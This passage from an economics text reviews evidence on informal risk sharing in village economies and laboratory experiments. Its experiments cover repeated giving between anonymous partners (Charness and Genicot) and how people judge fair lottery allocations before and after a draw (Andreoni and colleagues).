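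In all three villages, these predictions correlated more closely with actual consumption than those of full pooling or of a model in which gifts depend only on the current year. The better fit than full pooling is not surprising, because full pooling is a special case of the model, with a penalty so high that nobody leaves. Stronger evidence for the model is that it fully accounted for how consumption responded to income, which had been Townsend's puzzle. But it did not explain how consumption differed between households, since wealthier ones tended to consume less than it predicted.

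*Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (2015) adds that the standard model predicts steadier consumption than villagers actually have. Villagers may have better alternatives than living alone, such as looking for work in the nearest city or sharing risk with a few relatives and neighbours. In the fish example, a lucky village with a better alternative would be willing to give less.

It is also hard to tell from field data whether people help each other out of self-interest or affection, and two other studies that Ligon and colleagues report reached different conclusions. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that altruism played an important part in transfers between households in India and Pakistan. Susan Lund and Marcel Fafchamps found that rice farmers in the Philippines insured each other within networks of friends and relatives, but found little evidence that altruism was the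 reason.

### Strangers in a laboratory

An experiment can remove the influence of friendship and reputation by keeping the participants anonymous. Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, paired 94 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In every round, each person received a fixed income, and one of the two, chosen at random, also received 200 units. Each could then give the other any amount. The fixed incomes were either 70 units each, or 20 for one person and 120 for the other. After each round, the pair continued with a probability of 80% in some sessions and 90% in others. This probability took the place of the discount factor. When a match ended, everyone got a new partner.

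Charness and Genicot paid the participants for only one round, drawn at random at the end. If every round had counted, good and bad luck would have averaged out over the session, and the participants would have had little need to insure each other.

People who had just received the 200 units gave an average of about 24 when the chance of continuing was 80%, and about 49 when it was 90%. Those who had not received the 200 gave about 6 and 12, respectively. Between a quarter and a third of those who had received it gave nothing. With equal fixed incomes, full insurance would have required a gift of 100.

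Charness and Genicot also measured risk aversion, by asking participants beforehand how much of 100 units they would invest in a gamble. Someone who invested 30 later gave about 26 units more when lucky than someone who invested 80. For pairs with equal fixed incomes, the next table compares the median gifts from lucky participants with the largest gifts that could last according to the theory.

| Chance of another round | More risk-averse: predicted | More risk-averse: actual | Less risk-averse: predicted | Less risk-averse: actual |
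|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 31 | 20 |

The gifts change in the direction the theory predicts, but by less. The predictions are also rough, because Charness and Genicot derived them from a single investment choice and assumed that participants had no other income.

Kindness alone does not easily explain why a higher chance of another round doubled the participants' gifts. Their response to each other also looks strategic. For every 10 extra units a partner without the 200 gave in the first round of a match, the other person gave about 4.5 more whenever they were lucky. However, Charness and Genicot did not run a version in which every match ended after one round, so it is unclear how much people would have given with nothing to gain.

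Lucky participants gave about 34 units on average when partners' fixed incomes were unequal and about 48 when they were equal. The theory predicts the opposite, because a poorer person values insurance more and will pay more for it. Charness and Genicot suggest that people may find it easier to coordinate with an equal, or to identify with one.

The experiment does not test whether weights persist. It has only two possible states, so once each person has been lucky at least once, the best agreement depends only on who is lucky now. Observing anything like quasi-credit would require rounds in which neither partner was ahead.

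Charness and Genicot also describe an earlier experiment that Genicot ran with Abigail Barr in Zimbabwe. Villagers could form groups to share the winnings from a lottery they were about to choose. In some villages, members had to split everything equally, while in others they could secretly keep their own winnings. When the split was binding, more people joined, and they formed larger groups and took more risks. The villagers played only once, but they went on living together afterwards, so their choices do not show how people act when they will never meet again.

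### Fair before the draw and fair after it

The parties in these experiments had money at stake. Someone deciding between two other people has no selfish reason to reopen an agreement, but may still want to once part of the outcome is known. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on such decisions with 702 people at the University of California, San Diego.

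Each participant divided ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. A computer had already divided another ten, often unequally, and the family holding the winning ticket among the 20 would receive $10. Participants saw photographs of possible recipients but did not know which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

Suppose the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A. A participant who wants equal chances will give their own ten to family B. They then learn that the winning ticket is one of theirs, though not which one, and get an unexpected chance to change the allocation. If they split their ten tickets evenly, each family has an even chance from that point on. But judged from the start, the two decisions together give family A a 75% chance of winning, 50% through the computer's tickets and 25% through the participant's.

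In the four main versions of the experiment, 44% of choices followed this pattern, with participants first equalizing the families' overall chances and later splitting their own tickets evenly. In 17%, participants equalized the overall chances and kept them equal, as Machina's mother does when she refuses to toss the coin again. Among people who had made only advance decisions until then, 79% changed at least one allocation when they could. People who had already made decisions from both positions still tended to equalize overall chances before the draw and split their own tickets evenly afterwards.

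Most of them were not choosing at random between options they considered equally good. In one version, after their first allocation, participants could raise the prize from $10 to $15 by giving all their tickets to the family they had given fewer, but nearly half refused.

One explanation is that people want the families to have equal chances from the start, but give in to a different impulse after the draw. If so, those who know they tend to change their minds should want to prevent it. Andreoni and colleagues tested this with 72 people, who first made four decisions they could revise. In the next four rounds, they could give up the right to revise before they learned anything about the winning ticket. They chose to give it up 41% of the time, chose to keep it 30% of the time, and said they did not care the other 29%.

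Most of this apparent demand for commitment came from people who did not need it. Those who had never revised an allocation gave up the right to do so more than 65% of the time. Those who had twice moved from equal overall chances to an even split of their own tickets gave it up only 17% of the time and kept it more than half the time. When people deliberately kept the right to revise, they used it in 85% of cases. Many of those who gave it up may simply have wanted to avoid entering the same decision twice.

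In another version, 46 people had to decide before the draw what should happen if the winning ticket was one of theirs. A majority had begun by equalizing the overall chances. Yet 57% of their instructions called for an even split of their own tickets and only 16% for equal overall chances, so they had planned the change before they learned anything.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to treat people equally whenever differences between them are due to luck. Before the draw, this means making up for the computer's unequal allocation. After the draw, the computer's tickets have lost, so it means splitting the rest equally. Participants who explained their revisions often said they had followed the same logic both times. They had been consistent by their own standard, although they had not given the families equal chances overall.

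A judge who thought like this would undermine some good early agreements. The judge would approve the agreement for states A and B in advance, because it gives the agents equal prospects. Once the state was known, the judge would see one agent with everything and the other with nothing, and might order them to split the prize equally. The agents would then be no better off than if they had waited to bargain. Andreoni and colleagues see a similar problem in health insurance. Once someone falls ill, it seems unfair to charge them more, but if insurers can't, healthy people have less reason to buy insurance in advance.

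How people judge fairness does not settle how they ought to judge it. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether participants failed to notice the overall chances or noticed them but did not think they mattered. If participants failed to notice, explaining the arithmetic might change their decisions. If they noticed, they disagree with the mother about whether a chance that someone has already had still counts, and the number of people on each side is not an argument for either.

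*Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) compares a policy that gives 900 units of well-being to either Janet or John, with equal probability, and nothing to the other, with one that gives each of them 400 for certain. Both would prefer the gamble, which is worth 450 to each on average. Adler and Sanchirico nevertheless argue that a policymaker who cares about equality should judge each possible outcome separately, and may therefore choose the 400. They accept that this sometimes means rejecting what everyone concerned would prefer.

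Their view does not support the participants' behaviour either. Whatever the participant does with the tickets, one family gets $10 and the other gets nothing, so someone who cared only about equal outcomes would have no reason to prefer one division of the tickets to another, before or after the draw.

The participants in San Diego were also deciding for other people. Andreoni and colleagues mention an experiment by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen in which the players' own money was at stake. Some players revised their earlier choices once they knew who had been lucky, but they might have done so out of self-interest as much as fairness. In a study that Charness and Genicot describe, John Bone and colleagues asked pairs of people to agree in advance on how to share a risky prize. When they had only the division to settle, most pairs chose one that was good for both in expectation,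 and few seemed to mind that they might end up with unequal amounts. But the agreement was binding, so the experiment did not show whether the loser would have kept it.
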